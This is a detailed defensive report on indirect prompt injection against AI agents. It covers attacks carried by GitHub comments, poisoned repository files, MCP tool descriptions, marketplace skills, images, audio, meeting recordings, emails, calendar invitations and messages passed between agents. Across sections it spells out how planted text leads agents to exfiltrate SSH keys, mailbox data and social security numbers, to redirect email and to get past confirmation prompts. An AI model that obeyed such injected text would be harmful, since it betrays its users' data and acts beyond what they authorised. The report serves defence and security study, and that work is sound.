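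To test whether the attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo ran each of the 43 once on each of five current models, with simulated tools. Four models never carried out the injected instruction. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, did so in eight of the 43 runs, or 19%. It was the smallest and fastest of the five, so a project would be likely to choose a model like it for an agent that runs on every new issue. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the four that resisted, returned no answer in 22 of its 43 runs, which stops the attack but leaves the issue unsorted. The simulated agents only approximated the projects' real ones, so 19% is not an estimate of how often these attacks succeeded on GitHub.

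#### Poisoned project files

Zhu and colleagues studied a stronger attacker, one who can change any file in a repository, for instance by taking over a contributor's account. They planted code that would send a secret to an outside server in 20 real projects, and then asked Codex, running GPT-5.4, to do ordinary work on them without asking for approval. Across 1,920 runs, the share in which the secret got out depended heavily on the task:

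| Task | Runs in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

The agent tended to inspect installation files but run test files. It also warned the user less often when asked to run tests. Running tests was also the most dangerous task in smaller trials with other agents and models, although Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was consistently harder to attack.

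Adding security rules to the agent's configuration produced more warnings but no clear fall in successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run. This is partly an ordinary malware problem, because a developer who ran the same tests by hand would have run the planted code too. The agent makes it worse because it runs the tests within seconds and without much suspicion, while a developer might have paused first. For tests from an unfamiliar repository, the environment they run in probably matters more than the wording of the rules.

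### Plug-ins and skills

Most plug-ins for agents now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Before MCP, a developer who wanted an agent to use a calendar, a database and a messaging service had to write a separate connection for each. With MCP, each service supplies a *server*, a program that offers tools, and the agent application contains a *client* that can talk to any server.

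1. The client asks the server which tools it has.
2. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts.
3. The application puts these into the context window so that the model can choose among the tools.
4. When the model chooses one, the client sends the call to the server.
5. The server returns a result, which also goes into the context window.

The publisher writes both the tool descriptions (step 3) and the results (step 5). The descriptions are usually in the context window before the user has asked for anything, while the results enter it only when the agent uses the tool.

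According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, a server's list of tools may change. The server should notify subscribed clients of changes, but the notice goes to software, so the user may never hear of it. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. It also requires clients to distrust a tool's annotations, optional notes about its behaviour, unless they come from a trusted server. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles, so much depends on each client. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also locates the serious weaknesses particularly on the client side.

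#### The Invariant Labs demonstration

The best-known attack through tool descriptions appears in *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) by the security company Invariant Labs. The company wrote an MCP server with a tool that supposedly added two numbers, and connected it to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The attacker here is the server's publisher, who needs no access to the user's machine beyond that connection.

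The tool's description contained instructions that the user did not see. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read a configuration file that typically holds credentials for other services, and the user's private SSH key, which gives access to other computers. It sent both to the server as an extra input to the addition. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog didn't show the full input, so the user couldn't see that it included the private key.

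In a second experiment, the user also connected a trusted server for sending email. The description of the attacker's adding tool changed how the agent used the email tool, so every message went to the attacker, even when the user named another recipient. The agent never had to call the adding tool. A threat model that covers each plug-in separately would leave out this attack, because the publisher of the least trusted plug-in can influence how the agent uses all the others.

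Invariant Labs soon demonstrated that a hostile server could change its description after approval. The server ran alongside a trusted one for WhatsApp. According to NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the hostile server presented a harmless description at installation, replaced it after the second use, and obtained the user's messages.

The April notice reports no fix from Cursor. It advises client developers to show users the full descriptions, detect changes to them and isolate servers from one another. Ten days later Invariant Labs released a scanner for poisoned and altered descriptions, which it presents in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025). But in May 2026 the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, was still warning that a server the user already trusts can often gain new capabilities or data access without fresh approval. The July 2026 specification recommends showing users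 a tool's inputs before sending them, which would have let the user see the key in the first experiment.

#### Skills

A skill is a folder of written instructions for a kind of task, often with scripts. *SkillProbe* (2026) describes how agents load skills in three tiers to save space. Typically, the agent sees a short description of every installed skill from the start, reads the full instructions when a task seems to call for them, and opens the other files only if it needs them. A skill's author can therefore supply both text for the context window and code for the agent to run.

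Public marketplaces let almost anyone publish skills, and some of those skills are malicious. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills in a collection of 98,380. A single actor was behind 54.1% of the observed activity. The platforms removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned about 150,000 skills and confirmed 400 as malicious, 262 of them in three registries that already had security checks. By these counts, roughly two or three skills in a thousand are malicious, though neither scan can have caught every malicious skill.

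*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from the marketplace ClawHub and found that most came from a few large campaigns using methods already known from malicious software packages. One difference is that a skill runs during a task the user asked for, so stealing a password can look like setting up a login.

The marketplaces' own warnings are hard to use. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that ClawHub marked 46.8% of its skills as suspicious, Skills.sh 23% and SkillsDirectory 6%. Such different rates suggest that the scanners use different criteria for what counts as suspicious. A company that rejected every marked skill on ClawHub would lose nearly half the catalogue, but if it ignored the marks it would have no screening.

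### What a deployer can restrict

The most direct control is to restrict whose text the agent reads. *Agentic AI and Security* suggests a list of approved sources, so that an agent may search a software maker's documentation but not comments on Reddit. This works well if the agent needs only a few known sources, but badly for a support desk or an open-source project, where it has to read messages from strangers. An approved domain can also contain text from untrusted writers. GitHub, for example, hosts both a company's official documentation and issues that anyone can file. Cowork's list of permitted destinations failed for much the same reason.

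Filtering by author lets an agent keep reading a source but removes some of what outsiders wrote. For hidden text on GitHub, Nakibly and Babo recommend stripping what outsiders wrote and keeping what the project's members and bots wrote. When they stripped every HTML comment from the 43 attacks, GPT-5.6 Luna no longer followed any of them, but doing this across a project would also delete the markers its own agents rely on. The author filter has to use the platform's record of who posted, because anyone can type a maintainer's name into a comment.

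The filter can make mistakes even when the record is accurate. GitHub copies a project's template into each new issue or pull request, so the project's own hidden notes appear under the contributor's name. Of the 13,141 items that remained after the census's automatic screening, 60% consisted entirely of template text. GitHub also lists members who keep their membership private as contributors, so a strict filter would treat them as outsiders. Account age is no substitute, since the attackers' accounts had a median age of 2.8 years. Filtering also doesn't help if the repository's owner is the attacker. One account posted 11 of the 43 attacks in its own repositories, as bait for the agents of anyone who came to work there.

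For plug-ins, skills and dependencies, a team can pin the approved versions and review each new one before accepting it. Invariant Labs recommends storing a hash of each tool description, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. This would have caught the switched description in the WhatsApp case. The team has to keep reviewing updates, and if it falls behind, it will be running old versions with known flaws. Pinning gives no protection if the approved version was already hostile. It also gives less protection when the server runs on the publisher's machines, because the publisher can change what the tool does and returns without changing the description.

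Converting files and pages to plain text removes scripts and layout, and it often makes the agent better at its task. *PIXELRAG* (2026) found that a system reading raw HTML did worse than one reading plain text on nearly every benchmark, because the markup crowded out the content. But conversion also loses information, such as the structure of a page, and it is a limited defence because any instruction in the visible text survives. Hidden text may survive too, and the agent then can't tell it from the rest because the converter has discarded the formatting that concealed it. A converter that kept only what a reader would see would be more useful, but the results on Office files suggest that teams should test whether theirs does this.

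The remaining choice is to open risky material in a separate session with fewer permissions. *Agentic AI and Security* gives the example of a developer with a technical problem whose answer may be on Reddit. One session examines the code and writes a research plan. A second session, which can search the web but has no access to the code, carries out the plan and saves its findings. The developer reads the findings and passes them to a third session, which fixes the code. If a web page misleads the second session, an attacker can steal little from it.

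This requires the developer to do two rounds of reading, and the second session may do poorer research because it can't look at the code. The file of findings is the weak point, because it is only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy page it draws on, and it goes straight into a session that can edit code. A developer will probably notice a strange command in a one-page summary, but may well miss a bad recommendation in a long one, such as a plausible package with a hostile maintainer. Keeping the findings short helps, as does asking for something checkable, such as a version number or a link to the official documentation.

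Running a plug-in in a container, an isolated environment on the same machine, limits the damage if the plug-in's own code is malicious or insecure. It does not filter the text that the plug-in returns, so an isolated GitHub plug-in will still pass an issue written by a stranger to an agent that may have credentials for the repository.

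## Images, audio, video and screenshots

A photo, recording or screenshot can influence an agent in two ways. It may contain words that a person could also read or hear, such as a notice in a photo or a remark in a meeting, or it may contain a pattern in the pixels or sound that the model responds to but people don't notice. Someone who checks the material can catch the words but not the pattern, so the two need different defences.

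### How each medium becomes model input

Some systems run text recognition on an image and pass any words they find to the model as ordinary text. Others use a vision encoder, a neural network trained on images, which divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The language model processes these lists together with the prompt. It can still read a sentence in a photo, but there is no text version to inspect. The software around the model often shrinks large images first, so the model may receive a different picture from the one the user uploaded.

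*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar split in audio. Earlier systems transcribe speech and give the language model only the transcript. Newer ones feed it the sound directly, as tokens from a fixed vocabulary of sounds, as lists of numbers that preserve more detail, or as both. Direct input is faster and keeps information that a transcript loses, but again leaves no text to inspect.

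Video models usually receive a small selection of still frames. In an example from *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025), a model takes 16 evenly spaced frames from a two-minute video, about eight seconds apart. A four-second scene that a viewer would see can fall between two frames and never reach the model. Other systems pick the frames that best match the user's question. A system that also uses the soundtrack has to process it as audio.

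A computer-use agent operates a computer through its screen and takes new screenshots as it works. Some agents also receive a page's HTML, but for an agent that relies on screenshots alone, the current screenshot is its only view of the computer, including any adverts, notifications and chat messages on the screen. An inventory of the agent's inputs would therefore list everyone who can make something appear on the screen as a possible source of screenshot content.

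### Words that a person could read

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents on 306 web pages that imitated five services. The attacker could place a pop-up advert, post a chat message or send an email, and needed no knowledge of the model. A person watching the screen would usually have noticed the attacker's text, but the study assumed that the user had handed over the task and wasn't watching. The table gives the share of test cases in which the agent completed the attacker's task, averaged over three runs.

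| Service | Claude Sonnet 3.5, computer-use | Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer-use | Six browser agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 4.4% | 31.7% | 73.7–100% |
| Booking.com | 12.2% | 36.7% | 75.4–98.3% |
| BBC News | 0% | 16.7% | 49.1–96.5% |
| Messenger | 51.3% | 46.2% | 16.7–76.7% |
| Email | 44.9% | 37.2% | 30.0–50.0% |

The first two columns are better evidence about screenshots, because the browser agents could also read the injected text in the page's HTML. The browser agents also lacked the extra defences that Anthropic builds into its computer-use framework, and they were tested on different cases.

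The user's task made a large difference. On the email pages, a browser agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.7% of cases when the user had asked for replies, but in only 16.7% when the user had asked for a summary. Replying already involves sending messages, so one more message looks like part of the task. A warning in the system prompt lowered the attack's success rate for some combinations of model and service and raised it for others.

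These models are now old. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a newer public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. These results do not show a fall from the rates in the table, because the competition counted attempts rather than test cases, required attackers to conceal what the agent had done, and combined computer-use agents with coding and tool-calling agents.

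Text in a photo can steer a model just as text on a web page can. Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, added text to ordinary photos and gave them to GPT-4-turbo. When the text was plainly visible, the model produced the attacker's phrase in 73% to 100% of tests, depending on the wording. When the text blended into the picture, the highest rate was 64%. The attacker could only send images and read the model's answers. But the test favoured the attacker, because each prompt consisted of the image alone. An agent would normally also have a user's request, which might compete with the text in the photo.

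### Text and patterns that people miss

Some injected text is readable but too faint for most people to notice. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib report that such text worked against Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. When a user took a screenshot of a web page and asked about it, the browser passed the faint text to the model without separating it from the user's question. The attacker only had to control content on the page. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. They reported the flaw on October 1, 2025 and published it on October 21, but don't say whether Perplexity fixed it.

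In other cases the text becomes visible only after software shrinks the image. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrates this on Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. A user uploaded an image that looked harmless at full size but contained instructions when shrunk, and the agent sent data from the user's calendar to the attacker's email address. It didn't ask for confirmation because the user had connected the automation service Zapier with default settings that approved every tool call. The attack also worked on Google Assistant on an Android phone, Gemini's web interface and Vertex AI Studio, which displayed the original image rather than the one the model received. Trail of Bits doesn't report success rates or a fix.

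An attacker can also influence a model by making small changes across an image that leave it looking much the same to a person. In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried to make four commercial models produce a chosen sentence when describing a picture or answering a question about it, using 100 images for each task. The attack succeeded in 79–81% of tests on Gemini 2.5, 74–82% on GPT-4o, 53–58% on GPT-5 and 2–8% on Claude 4.5. In a further test with 1,000 images, the rate for GPT-5 was 54.4%. The attacker prepared the images on public models, without access to the internals of the commercial ones.

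The standard for success was lenient, though. A language model compared the answer with the attacker's sentence, and a similarity score above 0.3 out of 1 counted as a success. Scores for GPT-5's picture descriptions averaged only about 0.25. The attacker was also trying to get a sentence into an answer rather than trigger a tool call, so the figures don't show how often such an image would make an agent act.

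*MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that aim to change what an agent does. The attacker is an advertiser or merchant who controls one image on an otherwise trustworthy page and wants the agent to click something. A small image can have this effect because the model divides a fixed amount of attention among the patches of the screenshot, so an advert that gets most of it leaves little for the rest of the page. The attacker needs the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), so the threat mainly concerns agents that run on models anyone can download.

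An image can also influence an agent long after the agent receives it. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) planted images in the long-term memory of agents running GPT-4o-mini. With a single image, the attack succeeded in 36% to 45% of tests across four memory systems. Adding more images sometimes weakened the attack, because the images competed with one another when the agent searched its memory.

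### Sound, and the older voice assistants

A microphone picks up anyone in range, and earlier voice assistants typically acted on any voice they picked up. In 2017, DolphinAttack showed that some also acted on commands at frequencies people can't hear. According to *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), attacks on these assistants mostly assumed a quiet room and an idle device, and the assistants could carry out only simple commands. An audio agent can combine several tools to carry out one spoken request, and it may be listening while its user talks to someone else or while other people talk nearby.

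Liu and colleagues made 2,160 recordings in which an attacker's sound overlaps with the user's speech, and used them to test 11 models with simulated tools. Some of the attacker's sounds were outside the range of human hearing, some were too distorted for people to understand, and others were audible speech that a listener might not follow, such as a foreign language. On average, the models followed the attacker in 49.4% of tests. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate, 69.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the lowest, 27%. But Flash-Lite completed only 42% of requests when there was no attack, so its low rate may reflect poor comprehension rather than good security.

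This attacker only needs to play sound near the device and doesn't need access to the model. In physical tests at half a metre, attacks succeeded on average 69% of the time with the source directly in front of the device and 28% with it at the side. Twenty volunteers from the researchers' own laboratory then used a commercial phone with a built-in agent, Doubao. They rarely noticed the inaudible commands, which succeeded about 60% of the time. They noticed speech in an unfamiliar dialect but often couldn't understand it. The researchers informed the Doubao and Qwen teams and don't claim that either has fixed the problem.

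Chen and colleagues studied an attacker who alters a recording, such as a podcast or a piece of music, that the user later gives to a model. The attacker needs the model's weights but doesn't need to know what the user will ask. Across 13 openly available models, the average success rate ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the attacker's goal. The altered recordings were close to the originals by standard quality scores.

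Some of the recordings also caused commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral AI to make unauthorised tool calls in 41% to 65% of tests. The researchers had picked recordings that already worked on related open models, so a random selection would probably have succeeded less often. They reported the flaws to both companies.

There is little evidence about attacks using long audio. In the test with the longest clips, Chen and colleagues altered 15 seconds of clips lasting between one and ten minutes. The attack's success rate fell from 97% for the shortest clips to 58% for the longest, but rose to 89% when they altered 30 seconds of a ten-minute clip. They used only the smallest model, and the attack aimed only to make it act as if it could not process the audio. Their hardware couldn't handle clips longer than ten minutes.

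There is even less evidence about video that instructs an agent, and published attacks mostly have other aims. *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (2025) interferes with how a system picks frames, and reports success rates of 73% to 98% on videos of violence and crime across six models. *VidDoS* (2026) tries to slow a model down, which could be dangerous in a car but doesn't make the model follow an attacker's instructions. A team whose agent watches videos can reasonably assume that words in the frames and soundtrack carry the same risks as words in photos and recordings, but this is an inference from other media.

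### What filters miss and what a preview shows

A text filter may have nothing to check when a model takes in images or sound directly. A team can run text recognition or transcription first and filter the result, which should catch plainly visible or audible instructions. But they have to do this on the version the model will receive, because checking an image before the software shrinks it will miss words that appear only afterwards. Sound may have a similar problem, since the abstract of a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, lists audio transformations as another possible route for injection.

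Patterns that never form words are harder to detect. Chen and colleagues resampled or filtered recordings and checked whether the model's predictions changed, but this identified altered recordings little better than guessing. Asking the model whether its answer matched the user's request caught 28% of attacks. Comparing the model's attention to the recording with its attention to the user's request caught 93%, but this fell to 69% when the attacker adapted. This method also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model usually don't have.

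Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and recommends always showing the user exactly what the model receives. Such a preview would have revealed the text in the Gemini CLI attack. The user would see the selected frames of a video, or the transcript of a recording if the model works from the transcript and not from the sound. A preview also reveals accidental losses, such as small print that became illegible or a scene that fell between two frames.

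But a preview can't expose the images that Ding and colleagues made, which look ordinary to a person. It also does little for a computer-use agent that takes hundreds of screenshots while its user does something else. Trail of Bits therefore considers it more important that text in an image can't trigger a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit confirmation. One result from Chen and colleagues suggests that this would help. When the attack required a model to read a calendar and then send an email, Mistral's Voxtral-Mini often asked the user before sending, and the attack succeeded 59% of the time, against 83% and 95% for two other models. Software around the model could require this confirmation every time.

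### A meeting recording

Suppose a company holds an online meeting with a supplier about a late delivery, and an AI assistant takes the notes.

1. The conferencing software records the sound, either from each participant's own connection or from one microphone that several people share.
2. Speech recognition turns the recording into text.
3. Software adds a speaker's name to each passage, using account names or differences between voices.
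4. A language model summarises the transcript and lists decisions and tasks.
5. The assistant saves the transcript and summary on the company's drive, where other agents can find them.

Everyone whose voice gets into the recording is a writer, including the supplier's staff, a person talking in the background, and whoever made a video that a participant plays. By step 5, their words are in a document that looks like the company's own record.

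Influencing an AI notetaker's record of a meeting takes no technical skill. Schneier on Security's *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker* (2025) describes participants who tailor their remarks to influence the notes instead of trying to persuade their colleagues. If a supplier's manager announces that everyone has accepted a new delivery date, the summary may list this as a decision even though nobody replied. People can do the same to a human minute-taker, but a human can ask whether everyone agreed. The essay gives examples but no measurements, so it is unclear how often the tactic works.

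Transcription errors can change the record without any attacker. If speech recognition misses the word "not", a refusal becomes an acceptance, and the summary will repeat the mistake. Speaker names can be wrong too. A guest may be able to join under a false display name, and when people share a microphone, the software has to tell their voices apart. Liu and colleagues built a detector that separates overlapping voices to find injected commands. In tests with background noise from a meeting room, it raised a false alarm for 35% of harmless requests, compared with at most 1.5% for noise from a station, street, bus or park. This suggests that meetings are a difficult setting for software that separates voices, though the tests didn't measure errors in speaker names. If the software attributes a supplier's sentence to the finance director, an agent that relies on speaker names will treat it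 as having the director's authority.

A participant's audio could also carry a hidden signal. Chen and colleagues name online meetings as a likely setting, but they tested separate models and simple voice agents, not a meeting product. A notetaker that works only from a transcript may be less exposed than one that processes the audio directly, because speech recognition has to turn the signal into words before it can reach the language model. A person could then find those words in the transcript.

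The company can limit who gets into the meeting by requiring participants to authenticate and using a waiting room, as Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *How to Effectively Manage AI Meeting Assistants* recommends. These measures are meant to keep out unwanted AI notetakers. They also keep out uninvited speakers, but not the supplier, whom the company invited.

Harvard University Information Technology's *AI Assistant Guidelines* advise people to review and correct a summary before sharing it, and to state at the top that an AI wrote it and it may contain errors. The reviewer should have attended the meeting and should check important decisions against the recording, because a mistake in the summary may come from the transcript. The company could store the guest list with the transcript, so that software can treat the whole transcript as a guest's words. If the new delivery date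 affects a payment, the purchasing agent should look for an approval in the purchasing system, even if the meeting notes record one.

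## Email, calendar invitations, chat and messages from other agents

An attacker who sends a message chooses who receives it and when, while one who plants text in a web page or a file has to wait for an agent to open it. The recipient doesn't have to visit a site or download anything. An agent often reads the message before any person does, since many people use an assistant to avoid reading all their mail. Sending the same message to another thousand people costs almost nothing.

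Messages are also harder to screen, because they normally contain requests. A request to forward an employee's home address is suspicious on a web page, but a payroll office might well send one by email. A filter that looked only for instructions would flag many legitimate messages.

### The Copilot email

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), named by Aim Labs, was a Copilot flaw that an attacker could exploit with a single unopened email. According to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, anyone could send the email, from any address. The attack was triggered when an employee later asked Copilot about a subject the email seemed to cover. Copilot could search the employee's mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats, and anything it had retrieved for the conversation could leak.

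Copilot had no tool for sending email, so a team that listed only its tools would have found no obvious way for data to leave. The data left through Copilot's answer, which included the web address of an image with private data inside the address. The user's application automatically contacted that address to load the image. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces how three defences failed. A classifier for injected instructions failed to flag the email, a filter for outside links missed links written in one particular way, and the list of approved domains included a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses. Cowork's list of permitted destinations had a similar gap.

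Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May and published it in June, and neither company knows of an attack on a customer. As far as Aim Labs could tell, no setting available to a company's administrators would have prevented the leak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on Copilot that also began with an email, but the user had to click a link before any data left, which EchoLeak did not require. Microsoft fixed the earlier flaw in July 2024.

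### Calendar invitations and chat notifications

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistants mostly through the titles of calendar invitations. The attacker needed the victim's email address, and the victim's calendar had to accept the invitation. The attack began when the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, which led it to read the invitation. In most cases the harmful action came after that request had finished, when the user next said something like "thanks".

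As a safeguard, Gemini separates its agents. An orchestrator hands tasks to specialised agents for mail, the calendar or the home, and only the orchestrator can start another agent. Each specialised agent keeps its context to itself and returns only its output. But the calendar agent's output included event titles, so an attacker's text in a title reached the orchestrator, which could start any of the other agents. In the researchers' tests on their own accounts, invitations made Gemini open a window, switch on a boiler, delete an event, start a video call and send meeting titles to an outside server. An email could trigger some of the same actions.

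The study lists 14 scenarios and rates 73% of the threats as high to critical, although its own list gives 10 of 14, or 71%. The team didn't carry out all 14 scenarios. For planted disinformation, they cite someone else's demonstration, and they infer from their other results that an email could spread itself from one user's assistant to the next.

The ratings combine impact with likelihood, using a method adapted from car security. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. According to the study, most of the attacks need ordinary equipment (3), a computing graduate's skill (2), knowledge of the victim's address (2) and less than a day's preparation (3). They also have no restriction on timing (3) and rely on a common action by the user (2). These scores average 2.5, and anything from 2.4 up counts as "very likely". The researchers did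 not measure how often the attacks succeeded.

With a set of proposed defences in place, the average falls to about 1.17, just under 1.2, the upper limit of "unlikely". That estimate assumes an attacker would need a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of work. The team had told Google about the attacks in February 2025, and Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers for injected text. By August, Yair had found a way around these new defences by trial and error, without inside knowledge. The estimate now looks optimistic, although Google's defences weren't exactly the set that the study had scored.

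Yair's second attack, described in SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), used chat. On Android, Gemini can read out notifications, so anyone who could make one appear on the phone, through WhatsApp, Slack or a plain text message, could put text into the agent's input. The attack was triggered when the user asked Gemini to read the notifications, which people often do aloud while driving. The attacker could then make Gemini attribute an invented message to a real contact, open windows, join a video call or save a false fact to its long-term memory.

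The attack also got past the confirmation step. The user said "yes" to a harmless question, and Gemini's check counted it as the answer to a different question that the user had not heard or understood. A confirmation protects the user only if the software controls what the user is asked. Google confirmed in November 2025 that better classifiers had stopped the attack, and The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone used it outside research. Users can also stop Gemini from reading notifications. Kaspersky's *Attacks on Gemini* suggests hiding message previews instead, but users then have to open the app to read each message.

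### The ChatGPT email and the limits of filtering

In March 2026, OpenAI published part of an email that outside researchers had used against ChatGPT the year before. It looked like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring. Among ordinary tasks, it included an instruction to send an employee's name and address to an outside system, described as a compliance step that the assistant already had permission to perform. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to do deep research on the day's emails and check every source on the process for new employees. The figure applies only to that request, which helped the attacker because an agent told to check every source has a reason to contact the outside system.

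An obvious injected command, such as an order to ignore all earlier instructions, hardly ever appears in honest mail, so a classifier can learn to recognise its wording. The restructuring email has few such phrases. Recognising it as an attack depends on facts that aren't in the email, namely whether the meeting took place, whether anyone gave the assistant that permission, and whether the outside system belongs to the company. The employee could probably check all three in a minute, but a filter that receives only the message can't. If the company made the filter strict enough to catch this email, the filter would also block genuine requests from the personnel department. EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's classifier in much the same way. Ravia explains that its instructions seemed to be for the employee, and that it never mentioned an AI.

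The email OpenAI describes is probably the one in Radware's *ShadowLeak*, though OpenAI doesn't name the case. In ShadowLeak, ChatGPT's research agent had access to a Gmail account and the web, and one email could make it send private data from the inbox to an attacker. The agent browsed from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's company would have seen nothing unusual on its own network. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, OpenAI learned of the flaw in June 2025 and fixed it in early August, and there was no evidence of a public campaign against victims.

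ChatGPT's Safe Url feature applies the same idea as the refund cap in OpenAI's customer-service comparison. When it detects that information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, it either shows the user the data and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and has the agent try another way.

Safe Url protects against data leaks, but an email can do harm without leaking anything. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes an internal test in which a planted email made OpenAI's browser agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user wanted. A check for leaked data would probably have let the resignation through. OpenAI trained the agent against such attacks.

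### Messages from other agents

Under the inheritance rule, a reply from another agent deserves no more trust than the least trusted thing that agent has read. The rule is hard to apply to another company's agent. If a company's purchasing agent asks a supplier's agent for a delivery date, the company can verify who sent the answer, but the answer may still contain text from a stranger's email. The company usually doesn't know what the supplier's agent reads, so it can't complete the writer column of its inventory.

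In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) used a four-step attack to measure how far one piece of planted text can travel between agents. They built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent that answers questions from a staff database, and a notification agent that sends email. The database had a public table and a private one, and the database agent could open the private table only if the person asking had permission.

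1. The attacker, who has no such permission, gets text into a field of the public table. It could come from a junior employee, or from a customer's complaint that software files automatically.
2. An employee who does have permission asks a harmless question, and the database agent reads the altered record.
3. The database agent fetches the staff's social security numbers and returns them to the orchestrator with a request to email them.
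4. The orchestrator passes the request to the notification agent, which sends the numbers to the attacker.

The access control worked as designed. As with Tymshare's compiler, the attacker used the permissions of a program that was allowed to open the data.

Naik and colleagues wrote ten attack texts, each in one version that used the database's layout and one that didn't. They combined these with five harmless questions, three database sizes and ten repetitions, which makes 3,000 runs for each model. A run counted as a success only if the correct data reached the attacker's address. The results are given as

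E = total runs ÷ successful runs, rounded up

so an E of 20 means roughly one leak for every 20 questions. The table shows the range of E across the three database sizes.

| Model running all the agents | Attacker knows the layout | Attacker doesn't know the layout |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, otherwise no leaks | No leaks |
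| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

Keeping the layout secret helped only a little. The averages also include texts that hardly worked, and an attacker would choose a better one. Against GPT-4.1, one of the ten texts needed only 10 to 17 questions even when the attacker didn't know the layout.

Naik and colleagues warn that even a leak rate of 1 in 500 could expose a company of 100 people within five days. This assumes that all 100 can access the private table and each ask one question a day that could trigger the attack. Even then, if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in 500 questions is 1 − (499/500)^500, or about 63%.

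When Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the other agents, the attack succeeded about once in 6 to 16 runs, almost as often as when GPT-4.1 mini ran everything. The weaker model had paraphrased the attacker's instruction, and the paraphrase didn't show the stronger model where the request came from. With the roles reversed, the attack succeeded at most once in 84 runs, and in most conditions it never did. A team that can afford only one robust model should therefore use it for the agent that reads strangers' text, not for the orchestrator, where many teams would put it because that job looks more important.

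Claude Sonnet 4's resistance didn't hold when the researchers removed the notification agent and made the attacker's goal to copy private data into the public table. In that arrangement it too leaked, about once in 78 to 500 runs. All five models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The researchers tested no defence beyond access control, but they recommend monitoring every exchange between agents. Their result suggests that the monitor should also read what the database agent reads, because the exchange would contain only the paraphrase.

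### What a deployer can choose

Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded by email. The known-senders setting keeps out most strangers, but if a company applied the same rule to its mail assistant, the assistant couldn't help with email from new customers, job applicants or journalists. Nassi and colleagues point out that some attackers are people the victim knows, such as a spouse or coworker, and that earlier contact may be enough to make a sender "known".

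A rule that trusts email from known senders fails when an attacker steals a colleague's account. The attacker writes from the colleague's real address, so every check on the sender's identity succeeds, and can reply within an existing conversation. The rule may make things worse if the company lets the agent take more actions in response to mail from known senders. A forged sender field can have the same effect if the software doesn't verify it.

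**Reading on request.** An agent that processes mail on arrival lets the sender decide when it runs, possibly with nobody watching. If the agent waits for a request, a person is more likely to notice something odd, but it can't sort mail overnight or flag an urgent message. Waiting is also a weaker defence than it sounds, because in the Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT cases the user had asked for something first. Reddy and Gujral propose a stricter version, in which the assistant answers from internal sources and includes outside mail only if the user asks for it. That should have stopped EchoLeak when the employee's question was about internal matters, but not the ChatGPT attack, where the user asked about email. It would also leave a client's latest email out of an answer about a project unless the user remembered to ask for outside mail.

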